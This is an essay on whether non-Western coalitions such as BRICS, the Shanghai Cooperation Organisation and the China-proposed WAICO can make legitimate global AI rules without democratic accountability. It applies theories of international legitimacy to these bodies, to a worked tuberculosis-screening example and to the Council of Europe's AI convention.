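# Can non-Western coalitions make legitimate global AI rules without shared norms of democratic accountability?

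## Who makes international rules for AI

International AI governance is the loose collection of agreements, standards and organisations through which governments, and sometimes companies and researchers, try to influence how people build and use AI. No single authority runs it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. UNESCO, the G7, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the African Union have since produced their own texts.

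Until recently, most of the influential texts came from Europe, North America and their allies, but other groups of states now write them too. BRICS, whose eleven members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in July 2025. A year later, twenty-nine states signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts in Shanghai (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).

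Many governments in these groups do not answer to voters, and the members share no commitment that governments should. The groups' legitimacy, meaning their right to make rules, is therefore disputed. One common view is that rule-makers need democratic accountability, so the people subject to the rules must be able to demand reasons from the rule-makers and sanction or remove them.

### What counts as a rule, and which rules bind

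Most international texts on AI are declarations or recommendations, which are political promises. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains its AI principles, the OECD asks governments to promote AI that respects human rights and democratic values, invest in research and cooperate. The OECD defines its recommendations as not legally binding, but expects Adherents to "do their best to implement them". The law firm White & Case notes that AI principles from the OECD, the UN and the G7 place no legal obligations on businesses, and doubts that they have made national rules more consistent.

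Non-binding texts can still spread. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from it. Governments outside the OECD can also formally adhere to the Recommendation, and Saudi Arabia became one of ten to do so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

A technical standard is more specific, setting out, for example, how to test a system or what records a developer should keep. The *MAP AI Literature Review* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, describes standards as the step from abstract principles to specifications that someone can audit. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it becomes mandatory in practice when a law refers to the standard or a large buyer demands it.

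Treaties bind the states that consent to them. A government normally signs a treaty first and takes on its full obligations only after ratifying it, which means completing whatever approval its own law requires. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and WAICO's founding agreement are both treaties. The Italian newspaper La Verità reported in *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* that 38 states had joined the WAICO agreement as founders by November 2026 and that China was the first to ratify it.

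Some treaties also give an organisation the power to make further rules. An OECD "Decision", for example, binds every member that did not abstain when the governing council adopted it. The EU goes much further. Its AI Act applies directly as law in every member state and covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The UN General Assembly has no comparable power over states, but it can create bodies and appoint their members. In February 2026 it approved the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries.

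Measured against these categories, the newer groups' output is still modest. Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister who handles BRICS affairs, has acknowledged that the group has no common AI rules and is only aligning national positions, as Digital Watch reported in *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping in which China and Russia are the leading powers, adopted an AI declaration in September 2025 under which members cooperate on applications and investment "on a voluntary basis", in the translation that Geopolitechs published as *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. WAICO has a treaty, but it creates an organisation and does not yet require anyone to build or use AI differently.

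### Who gets to join

Western-led bodies mostly choose their members. In its *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), the OECD describes its members as countries that share a commitment to democracy, human rights, the rule of law and open markets. Candidates must pass this values test to join. Officials also weigh a candidate's economic importance, the benefit to both sides and the balance of the membership, and they use outside indicators of corruption, human rights and the rule of law. Existing members then decide by consensus, and in 2014 they put accession talks with Russia on hold.

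In the same document, the members agreed that the OECD "need not be universal to be effective", though they also wanted countries everywhere to apply its standards. The OECD therefore encourages governments outside it to adopt its AI principles, but only members sit on the council that wrote the principles and revised them in 2023 and 2024.

The G7 is narrower still, with seven wealthy democracies as members and no procedure for applying. The Global Partnership on AI is wider. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, and it now has 46 member countries plus the EU. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a newcomer must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, show an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", supply competent experts and pay €20,000 a year. The existing members must also agree unanimously.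 These conditions concern a government's commitments on AI and do not include free elections at home. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026.

Any member state, whatever its form of government, can take part in UNESCO's work on AI ethics or in the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up. Regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) admit states by geography. The EU does too, but it also requires applicants to be democracies.

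BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation are selective too. Their existing members decide whom to admit, and neither makes democracy a condition. The members do not always act together. The Shanghai group's AI declaration lists nine states but not India, which belongs to the organisation. Unlike both groups, WAICO has been presented by China as open to any sovereign state.

Demand for such bodies comes partly from countries that earlier ones left out. A United Nations advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN system and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

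### A map of fifteen instruments

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft paper from June 2026, tried to put the whole field on one chart. They picked fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and scored each from its public documents. They recorded how it admits members and how much formal structure it has, with a point for each of five features: a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, rules for voting and a settled list of members. For priorities, they marked each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on a series of principles and combined five of the marks into an index:

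orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible value, which requires zero each for sovereignty, development and openness, and one each for rights and safety: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

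Eight of the fifteen rows give the shape of the result. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership.

| Instrument or body | Entry | Orientation | Breadth | Development (0–2) | Formal structure (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | universal | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | universal | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
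| UNESCO Recommendation | universal | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | universal | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | values test | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

All eight Western and like-minded cases in the full set score below zero, and none gets the top mark for development. BRICS and the African Union score well above zero but admit only some states. Guey and colleagues found only two cases that combined universal entry with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. These were WAICO and the Chinese initiative of 2023, which is a declaration with no organisation behind it. Their main finding is therefore that no body that existed at the time combined open entry, the absence of a values test and an agenda that put development first.

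They anticipate the objection that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership and a mandate to close the digital divide, already fills the gap. Their reply, which seems fair, is that the ITU is a technical agency, whereas WAICO would be a general organisation for governing AI.

UNESCO is a harder case for the gap that Guey and colleagues describe. They score its Recommendation as having universal entry, the top mark for development and an orientation of +1.0, half a point below China's initiative. They still place UNESCO near the centre of the chart because it bases its development agenda on human rights. The gap is therefore real only on a fairly strict reading, in which "development first" means a lighter emphasis on rights as well as a heavy emphasis on development. The orientation score is also hard to interpret because its formula has three terms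 on one side and two on the other. A text with full marks for everything would score +1.0 and appear to lean towards sovereignty, even though it favours neither side.

Another reason for care is that four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at a university in Rio de Janeiro, so all of them work in countries that later signed the WAICO agreement. They published their data for others to check, but they did the coding themselves and did not test whether independent coders would give the same marks. Some of their marks look debatable. For example, they record entry to the OECD's principles as a matter of capability, although the OECD lists democracy among the values its members share.

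The low mark for WAICO's formal structure is out of date because it was given in June 2026, when the organisation was still a proposal. Governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), so WAICO now has a charter and a list of founding states. The signing also bears on the paper's prediction that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. Brazil and Serbia, both members of the partnership, were among the first to sign.

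### What "non-Western" does and does not mean

A non-Western coalition is a group of states founded or led by countries outside North America, Europe and their allies. The term does not specify how the members govern themselves, as three founding or early members of BRICS illustrate.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg uses ratings from thousands of country experts to classify states as liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies or closed autocracies. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists Brazil and South Africa as electoral democracies in 2025, meaning that they have free, fair and recurring elections and enough freedom of speech and association for a reasonable contest. The United States is in the same category, having lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years.

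*Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (De Godoy and Perovano, 2026) describes a partial and fragile democratic recovery in a country where supporters of a defeated president stormed Congress and the Supreme Court in January 2023. But Brazil is still a democracy, and its voters can remove the government that signs an AI agreement on their behalf.

India is the contested case. Its voters have repeatedly voted out national governments, yet Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds elections without the freedoms that would make them fair. They acknowledge that the line between electoral democracies and electoral autocracies is uncertain, and estimate that the world has between 74 and 95 democracies, but India is not among the borderline countries. Whether India counts as the world's largest democracy therefore depends on whether the test is elections alone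 or V-Dem's wider criteria.

V-Dem classifies only two of the eleven BRICS members as democracies. The Western-led bodies have a much larger share of democracies, but they also include some autocracies. Hungary and Türkiye, both OECD members, were electoral autocracies in 2025. The Global Partnership on AI has at least six autocracies: Hungary, Türkiye, Serbia, India, Saudi Arabia and Mexico, which is a borderline case. The two groups also differ in professed commitment, since OECD members declare that they share democratic values, while BRICS does not make such a declaration a condition of joining.

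Whether coalitions of the second kind can make legitimate global rules for AI depends on whom the rules must be legitimate for. That could be the governments that sign, the people who live under those governments, or people affected in countries that never joined. It also depends on the kind of rule, since a declaration that any state may ignore needs less justification than a decision that binds a state that voted against it. Finally, it depends on the standard of legitimacy, which may be whether governments and the public believe that a body has the right to make rules, or whether it has that right regardless of what anyone believes.

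## What makes an international body legitimate

A legitimate international body has a right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006), a much-discussed paper, divides that right into two parts. First, the people who run the body must be morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. Second, the people under the rules must have a reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, that does not depend on liking each rule. For example, someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to obey even a rule she thinks pointless.

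This right is different from legality. A ratified treaty legally binds a state unless it conflicts with one of a few absolute prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, few if any theorists think a state's consent is enough to morally justify an international body's authority.

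Power also differs from legitimacy. A poor country may follow the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) because staying outside would do too much harm to its economy, whether or not the WTO has any right to impose them.

On most accounts, effectiveness contributes to legitimacy but is not the same thing. Once a country has settled which side of the road to drive on, almost everyone complies out of self-interest, so nobody needs to ask whether the rule is legitimate. Legitimacy comes into question when people agree that they need a common arrangement but disagree about which one. A legitimate body still has the right to rule over a government that would have done better under a different arrangement.

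Buchanan and Keohane also separate legitimacy from justice. They argue that people disagree too deeply about justice to make it a condition of legitimacy, and that progress towards justice needs working institutions, including flawed ones.

### Having the right and seeming to have it

A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it has that right. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, shows how the two can differ. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought humanitarian goods from 3,614. An independent committee reported in 2005 that more than half of these companies had paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Any government that trusted the programme before then thought it had more authority than it deserved, because the corruption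 damaged its normative legitimacy whether or not anyone knew.

A body can also lose its perceived legitimacy without doing anything to forfeit its right to act. Suppose an office warns hospitals about faulty medical devices. Its members joined freely, it publishes its data, and its warnings save lives. Then a false rumour spreads that manufacturers pay for its verdicts, and doctors stop listening, though the office has as much right to issue warnings as before.

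Surveys can measure whether people consider an international body legitimate, but judging whether it is legitimate requires an argument. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish empirical research, which maps and explains the rules on AI, from normative research, which judges the procedures behind those rules and their outcomes against ideals such as democracy and justice.

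Buchanan and Keohane also care about perception, because they think international bodies will thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate. Realists in international relations doubt that such beliefs influence governments much. In the simple version of their theory, states struggle for survival, want more power than their rivals and cooperate only superficially. If realists are correct, it still makes sense to ask whether a coalition has the right to make rules, but the answer will have little effect on what states do.

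### The consent of states

Traditionally, an international body is considered legitimate if states agreed to it through the recognised procedures of international law. A stricter version also requires states to renew their consent from time to time, so that they can check whether the body is doing its job. Either version suits a coalition of mixed political systems, since each government's consent counts whatever its values.

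Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent is not enough to make an international body legitimate, and that requiring every state's consent would let any tyranny veto it. Many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so they are illegitimate themselves and can't make a body legitimate by signing a treaty. Consent can also be merely nominal, as Buchanan and Keohane say it was in the Uruguay Round of trade talks from 1986 to 1994, when poor countries formally agreed to the new rules because the alternatives were so unattractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that larger and richer states also send better-resourced negotiating teams and usually lose less if talks collapse.

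Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks that Buchanan and Keohane attack a straw man, because consent may well be necessary for legitimacy even if it is not sufficient. He argues that consent protects small states from bullying by great powers, which can also protect democracy and human rights within those small states. Buchanan and Keohane argued that weak states have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them, where weak states hold a numerical majority. Karlsson Schaffer calls this contentious and replies that some institutions represent weak states unequally or not at all.

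These two positions are more compatible than they look. If an unelected government cannot speak for its people, other governments should not treat its signature as the people's agreement. But that does not entitle them to impose rules on the country without its government's consent, because its people would then have no representative at all, rather than a poor one. Requiring state consent does more to protect a country from outsiders than to justify authority over the people inside it.

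Consent also has a practical defence, which is that states, even undemocratic ones, respond to their people more than any other institution in the international system does. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Thomas Christiano builds on this argument. He holds that international institutions are legitimate to the extent that highly representative states, mostly democracies, have consented to them after fair negotiation, provided that the institutions do not systematically undermine basic human interests and rights. A state's refusal to consent deserves respect unless it is irrational. Because many states are unrepresentative and fair negotiation is rare, the existing international system may have some legitimacy by this standard, but not much.

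### Participation, results and procedure

Another family of standards comes from the study of the European Union. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf based his on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he says that binding decisions have input legitimacy when they come from the authentic preferences of the people they bind. They have output legitimacy when they serve those people's common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. Output legitimacy requires safeguards against abuse, such as independent courts and guaranteed individual rights, as well as efficiency.

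Consensus decisions do very well on input legitimacy, since a party that has agreed cannot easily complain, but worse on output legitimacy, because the search for agreement may block any effective solution.

Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, writes that within democratic states, neither good results nor participation can fully make up for a lack of the other. He argues that in international negotiations, reasonable voters can expect their government only to do better than it would without a deal, not to win everything. An agreement that touches sensitive interests therefore gets its legitimacy from the electoral accountability of the governments and parliaments that accepted it. Strictly, this legitimacy covers only the original agreement, not what officials or judges later make of it.

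On Scharpf's account, when a coalition includes many governments that citizens cannot vote out, those governments' signatures add no electoral accountability to an agreement, so its legitimacy depends on its results. A coalition of democracies also has a problem with input legitimacy when its decisions affect outsiders. Scharpf's example is the German central bank's interest rates, which could put people out of work in France, where nobody had voted for those rates.

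Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, describes it as government with the people. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by how accountable the policy-makers are and how transparent, inclusive and open to civil society the process is. These qualities can conflict. For example, admitting many outside groups makes a body more inclusive, but may make it worse if most of them represent business.

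Schmidt and Wood note that scholars often let good results make up for weak participation, or strong participation for poor results, which is more generous than Scharpf's remark about democratic states. They do not extend this to procedure. An excellent process cannot make up for bad results or for citizens having no say, but a bad process can cast doubt on both results and participation. So a coalition of unelected governments would gain some legitimacy by publishing drafts and consulting widely, but this would not make up for its citizens' lack of a say.

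### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions

Buchanan and Keohane combine several of these ideas in their Complex Standard, meant as a middle way between state consent and global democracy. They think global democracy is out of reach because there is no global public and no political structure through which one could act.

Their standard starts with three conditions about what a body does. The weakest, minimal moral acceptability, requires that a body not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which are physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations.

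An international body must also provide comparative benefit, meaning goods that people could not get without it. If a feasible alternative would do significantly better, without excessive costs of switching, that counts against the body. It need not be the best imaginable, but if it could easily improve and keeps failing to, one may suspect that its leaders are incompetent or not serious. One example offered is the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003.

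The last of these three is institutional integrity, which means there is no gross gap between what a body professes and what it does. Their examples of such a gap include the Oil-for-Food Programme and the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

A body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. It could fail one and still be legitimate if the alternatives were grim and it was able and willing to improve.

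Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets the conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements about information. A legitimate body must give those who hold it to account reliable information in a form they can use. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the body's goals and the choice of who holds it to account. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. If a body refuses to release the information, people may conclude that it is hiding a problem, as a used-car buyer would if the seller refused to let a mechanic inspect the car.

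This part of the standard also depends on people the body does not control, such as campaigners, independent experts and national legislators, to gather scattered facts, check them and make them public.

### Why the consent of democracies is the crux

The remaining condition is the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A coalition of autocracies could, in principle, avoid abuses, provide benefits, keep its promises and open its files, but it could not supply the consent of democracies.

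Buchanan and Keohane make the consent of democratic states a condition of legitimacy mainly to protect self-determination. If an international body imposed rules on a democratic state without its consent, it would override the people's right to govern themselves. But that right does not entitle a majority to persecute a minority or wage an unjust war, so a body that restrains such a war does not lose its legitimacy because the warring democracy objects. A few democracies may also prefer to stay out, as Switzerland did with the UN until 2002. The condition is therefore a strong presumption that a body is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states, but no single democracy has a veto.

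The condition also allows autocracies to be members. Buchanan and Keohane developed it for bodies such as the WTO, which has many undemocratic members. A non-Western coalition that includes enough consenting democracies can meet it.

Buchanan and Keohane do not say how many democracies must consent for an international body to be legitimate, or which ones. This omission matters more for a new coalition than for the near-universal bodies they had in mind. Suppose ten autocracies write rules that apply only to themselves. No democratic people has lost any self-determination, so the main argument for requiring democratic consent does not apply. But Buchanan and Keohane also argue that democratic consent lets at least some voters and parliaments hold the body to account, and a body made up of ten autocracies would lack that check. If its rules began to constrain foreign companies or became a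 standard for world trade, the self-determination argument would apply as well.

Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that the condition guarantees little. Weak democracies may have no real choice about joining, and popular control weakens as officials delegate to other officials further from voters. Democracies also tend to be richer and to answer to their own citizens, so a body that answers only to democracies may work against the world's poorest people. A group of wealthy democracies would meet this condition almost automatically but could still fail the rest of the standard.

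Karlsson Schaffer uses these admissions against them, asking why democratic consent should be necessary at all if it is often involuntary and the voter's influence is merely nominal. A fair reply is that a weak safeguard can still be worth requiring when the alternative is no safeguard, as long as nobody mistakes it for a strong one.

His questions about counting are harder to answer: whether India and Iceland should weigh the same, whether democracy is all-or-nothing or comes in degrees, and what happens when democracies disagree. India's status as a democracy is disputed, so the answers can decide whether a coalition has a huge democracy behind it.

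Karlsson Schaffer also objects more broadly that Buchanan and Keohane treat political disagreement as a lack of knowledge. They expect standards to rise as people learn more about human rights, but he thinks people already know enough and want different things. He also asks who benefits under their standard of comparative benefit. A body that prevents irregular migration may please both origin and destination governments while harming the migrants.

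Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance*, warns that starting from democracy prejudges what legitimacy requires, because that depends on the communities that have to accept a body's authority. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. This claim is modest and fairly hard to deny. If a body prevents many deaths that nobody else would prevent, that is some reason not to obstruct it.

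### More power needs more justification

How much legitimacy a body needs may depend on what it does. In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, the political theorist Scherz argues that one fixed standard will be too demanding for a technical office or too lenient for a body that resembles a government. Her reason is that rules can reduce people's autonomy, both by limiting the lives they can choose and by subjecting them to rules they didn't help make. The more a body can do either, the stronger the justification it needs.

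Scherz measures power along four dimensions:

- scope, or how many issues a body can make rules about;
- the sensitivity of those issues, from technical formats to fundamental rights;
- whether the rules apply directly or only after states put them into national law;
- the actual impact, including side effects on outsiders.

From these she derives three levels. The International Telecommunication Union is an example of the lowest and the EU of the highest. Every body must be open to outside scrutiny and provide comparative benefit, and each higher level adds requirements to those of the level below.

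| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: narrow technical rules | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium: wider or more sensitive rules that states must put into law | Work actively not to undermine them | A procedure for contesting rules | Consultation of those affected |
| High: rules that apply directly | Protect them, with enforcement | Representation through democratic states | Rights for individuals and states |

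At the lowest level, Scherz treats the consent of democratic states as an indicator of legitimacy, not a necessary condition. If few or no democracies approve of a technical body, something may be wrong with it. At the highest level, democracy becomes central, because directly binding rules bypass national parliaments and people need a replacement for the vote they have lost.

By this standard, an AI body that shares training courses needs little justification because it gives no orders. A treaty that obliges governments to license certain systems needs more. Inspectors with a right to enter data centres would need more still, as would officials who could order a company to shut a model down. A formally voluntary rule can also need more justification, because Scherz counts a rule as directly binding if a state finds it almost impossible to refuse.

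For decades few people worried about the EU's democratic credentials. Scharpf attributes this to policies that did not seem to threaten sensitive interests. The question became pressing as the EU moved into areas such as environmental protection, employment and security. Early acceptance of an international body is therefore poor evidence that it has a right to the powers it acquires later.

The encyclopedia notes a doubt about holding weaker bodies to lower standards. Buchanan has argued that many international institutions claim less than states do, because they permit actions more often than they command them. The WTO, for instance, authorises a wronged country to retaliate but does not require it to. Yet such decisions can greatly affect people's welfare, whoever carries them out. Scherz's account answers part of this doubt by including actual impact. Adams, Scherz and Schmelzle (2019)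 emphasise in *Legitimacy beyond the state* that purpose matters as well as power. A court, for example, needs independence from the governments it judges, which may justify making it less accountable to them.

### Thirty governments and a test for medical AI

Suppose thirty governments, fifteen elected and fifteen not, ratify a treaty on AI programs that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Under the national laws that implement it, hospitals may buy only programs that find at least 90 per cent of the cases in a test set of X-rays. A committee of nine specialists runs the test and can raise the pass mark by majority vote. It publishes the scores, but not the X-rays or its minutes. Manufacturers advise the committee, but no patients' groups do. Two of the elected governments signed mainly because a lender made a health loan conditional on their signing.

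Under the simplest version of state consent, the test is legitimate in all thirty countries. Requiring that consent be voluntary would exclude the two borrowers, but it would not exclude any of the fifteen unelected governments for being unelected.

Scharpf's input standard divides the countries differently. Voters in only fifteen of them can punish the government that signed, although hospitals in all of them follow the same rule. If the committee later raises the pass mark to 95 per cent, the input argument weakens in those fifteen too, because their parliaments approved the original treaty but not the new figure.

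Output legitimacy depends on how patients fare. If hospitals previously used programs that found 70 per cent of cases, the test leads to 2,000 more diagnoses for every 10,000 people with the disease. But approved programs may cost more. A rural clinic that can no longer afford one goes from finding 70 per cent of cases to whatever its staff can find unaided, so total diagnoses can rise while fewer of the poorest patients are diagnosed.

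Throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made, is poor here, and that weakens the argument for output legitimacy, which depends on results. Outsiders have no access to the X-rays, so they can't check whether the images resemble those of rural patients, and the manufacturers' privileged access gives people a reason to ask.

By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the body's membership is less of a problem, but its secrecy is a serious one. Fifteen democracies consent, two of them under pressure, so there is probably no presumption against the body, and having unelected members does not create one. The test violates no basic right and appears to do some good. The main failing is the closed files, which the committee could correct by opening its minutes and letting independent researchers examine the X-rays. Even then, if the test harms people in countries where journalists and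 patients' groups cannot work freely, the outsiders on whom Buchanan and Keohane rely may never find out.

Scherz would probably place the committee at her medium level, since health is a sensitive subject and states still write the rule into law. The committee would then need a complaints procedure and consultation with patients, and it has neither. The two borrowers could hardly refuse, so for them it would have to meet the highest standard, which includes representation through democratic states. Scherz leaves open how a body with both democratic and undemocratic members should provide that representation. If hospitals were free to ignore the test, it would need much less justification.

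If the members were thirty unelected governments and the test stayed the same, the plain state-consent verdict and the number of diagnoses would not change. But the body would lose its input legitimacy, and Buchanan and Keohane's presumption would now count against it, at least once its rule affects people in democracies.

If thirty elected governments agree on a test for AI programs, they may still keep the minutes of their meetings closed and leave rural clinics without the programs. If the test also excludes a cheap program made in a poor country that never joined the agreement, the people who lose their jobs there can't vote in any of the thirty countries.

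## Two meanings of democratic accountability: between states and within them

Governments that want to replace Western-led rule-making and those that defend it both ask for more democracy in world affairs but mean different things by it. China and BRICS mostly mean equality among states, in which every country has a say in international rules whatever its size, wealth or political system. The Council of Europe and many political philosophers mostly mean democratic accountability, in which rule-makers answer to the people who live under their rules.

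Accountability between states can exist without accountability within them, and the reverse is also true. If thirty absolute monarchies write rules together and each casts one vote, the states are equal, but their subjects cannot remove anyone in power. If an elected American president cuts foreign customers off from an American AI model, American voters can punish the president, but the customers' governments had no vote on the decision.

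Giving each state one vote also gives people unequal weight. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as China, with 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan has about 140,000 times the weight of each Chinese citizen. Defenders of equal votes for states accept this because the purpose is to stop large countries from ruling small ones.

### Equality among states in the BRICS and Chinese texts

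In their July 2025 statement on AI, BRICS leaders warned that a growing number of competing initiatives could worsen the "legitimacy gap of global governance on digital matters". They proposed putting the UN at the centre, giving developing countries a meaningful role in its decisions and respecting each country's right to regulate AI within its own borders. The gap they describe is between states that write the rules and states that do not.

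The leaders ask for accountability from developers and operators of AI systems. They want independent audits for bias, transparency about AI models' inputs and outputs, and human supervision, all within national law. They give governments the "fundamental and leading role" in governing AI and promise to cooperate with companies, researchers and civil society. They don't mention any duty of governments to answer to citizens, and never use the words "democracy" or "democratic".

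In the New Delhi Declaration of September 2026, BRICS leaders committed themselves to a "legitimate, democratic and accountable" international system and to a more democratic UN Security Council. The measures they proposed concern the standing of states: a stronger voice for Africa, Asia and Latin America, a better geographical balance among UN staff, and no national monopoly on senior UN posts. The leaders also endorsed democracy and human rights "for all", but in the same sentence they called for respect for the "diversity of national systems", which leaves each government to decide what democracy means at home.

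China published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, in June 2026. *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that at the launch, the planning official Zhou Haibing called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, described Chinese training programmes for developing countries and condemned technological monopolies. Xi Jinping had stated the underlying principle more directly in September 2025, when he launched China's Global Governance Initiative. He argued that all countries, whatever their size, strength or wealth, should take part equally in global governance, and called for more democracy in international relations.

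The case for accountability between states is serious. Most countries have had no part in the leading AI initiatives, and a government that joins later usually has to accept a text that others wrote. Many BRICS members were once ruled as colonies by governments that were democratic at home.

BRICS members do not always follow the principle of equality among states themselves. Russia invaded Ukraine, and both Russia and China hold permanent Security Council seats with a veto, one of the UN's largest departures from that equality. In New Delhi, both repeated their support for a "greater role" for Brazil and India at the UN, which commits them to very little.

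### Answering to citizens: the Council of Europe's convention

The most developed attempt to write democratic accountability into an AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (text reproduced by the Council of the European Union, 2024) requires governments that join to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine the separation of powers, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also try to protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely.

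Suppose a city's software wrongly rejects a woman's claim for housing benefits and violates her rights. Under the convention, her government should have measures in place so that officials document the system, she can get enough information to contest the decision, and she can complain to a competent authority. This duty goes only as far as the country's other international obligations require, and it must fit the country's legal system.

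Each government must also appoint an independent overseer with enough powers, expertise and money to check compliance. The government must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and regularly after that, and try to have important questions about AI discussed in public. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, but it cannot fine anyone or overrule a government. Enforcement therefore happens mostly through domestic courts and regulators that can rule against the state. In a country without such institutions, the convention would give the woman little help.

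The convention has large gaps. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, though they must still respect international law and their own democratic processes. It also excludes most research on systems not yet in use. The BRICS statement covers only non-military AI, so neither text helps citizens control how their armed forces use AI.

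Under the convention, a company acting for a public authority has to meet the same standards as the authority. For other companies, each government must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, Norway chose to apply the obligations, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes most private-sector activity as exempt and expects this to limit the convention's effect. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* also describes a get-out clause for business. "Exempt" is a little too strong, since every government must address the risks, but a government that wants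 to do little can easily do so.

Sources disagree about whether the convention is in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) is almost certainly wrong in saying that Britain, France and Norway were among those that had ratified it and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025. In October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Britain and Norway had only signed, and France was not on the list. The Council of Europe (2026) dates the EU's ratification to 15 May 2026 and also counted 21 signatories when Albania signed a month later.

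The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty's waiting period would delay its entry into force until April 2027.

Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, legal checks and new national laws, all of which take longer than signing. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would start interpreting the convention and monitoring how they apply it. Meanwhile, they can take credit for signing. A signature still has some legal effect, because a signatory must not defeat a treaty's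 purpose before ratifying it.

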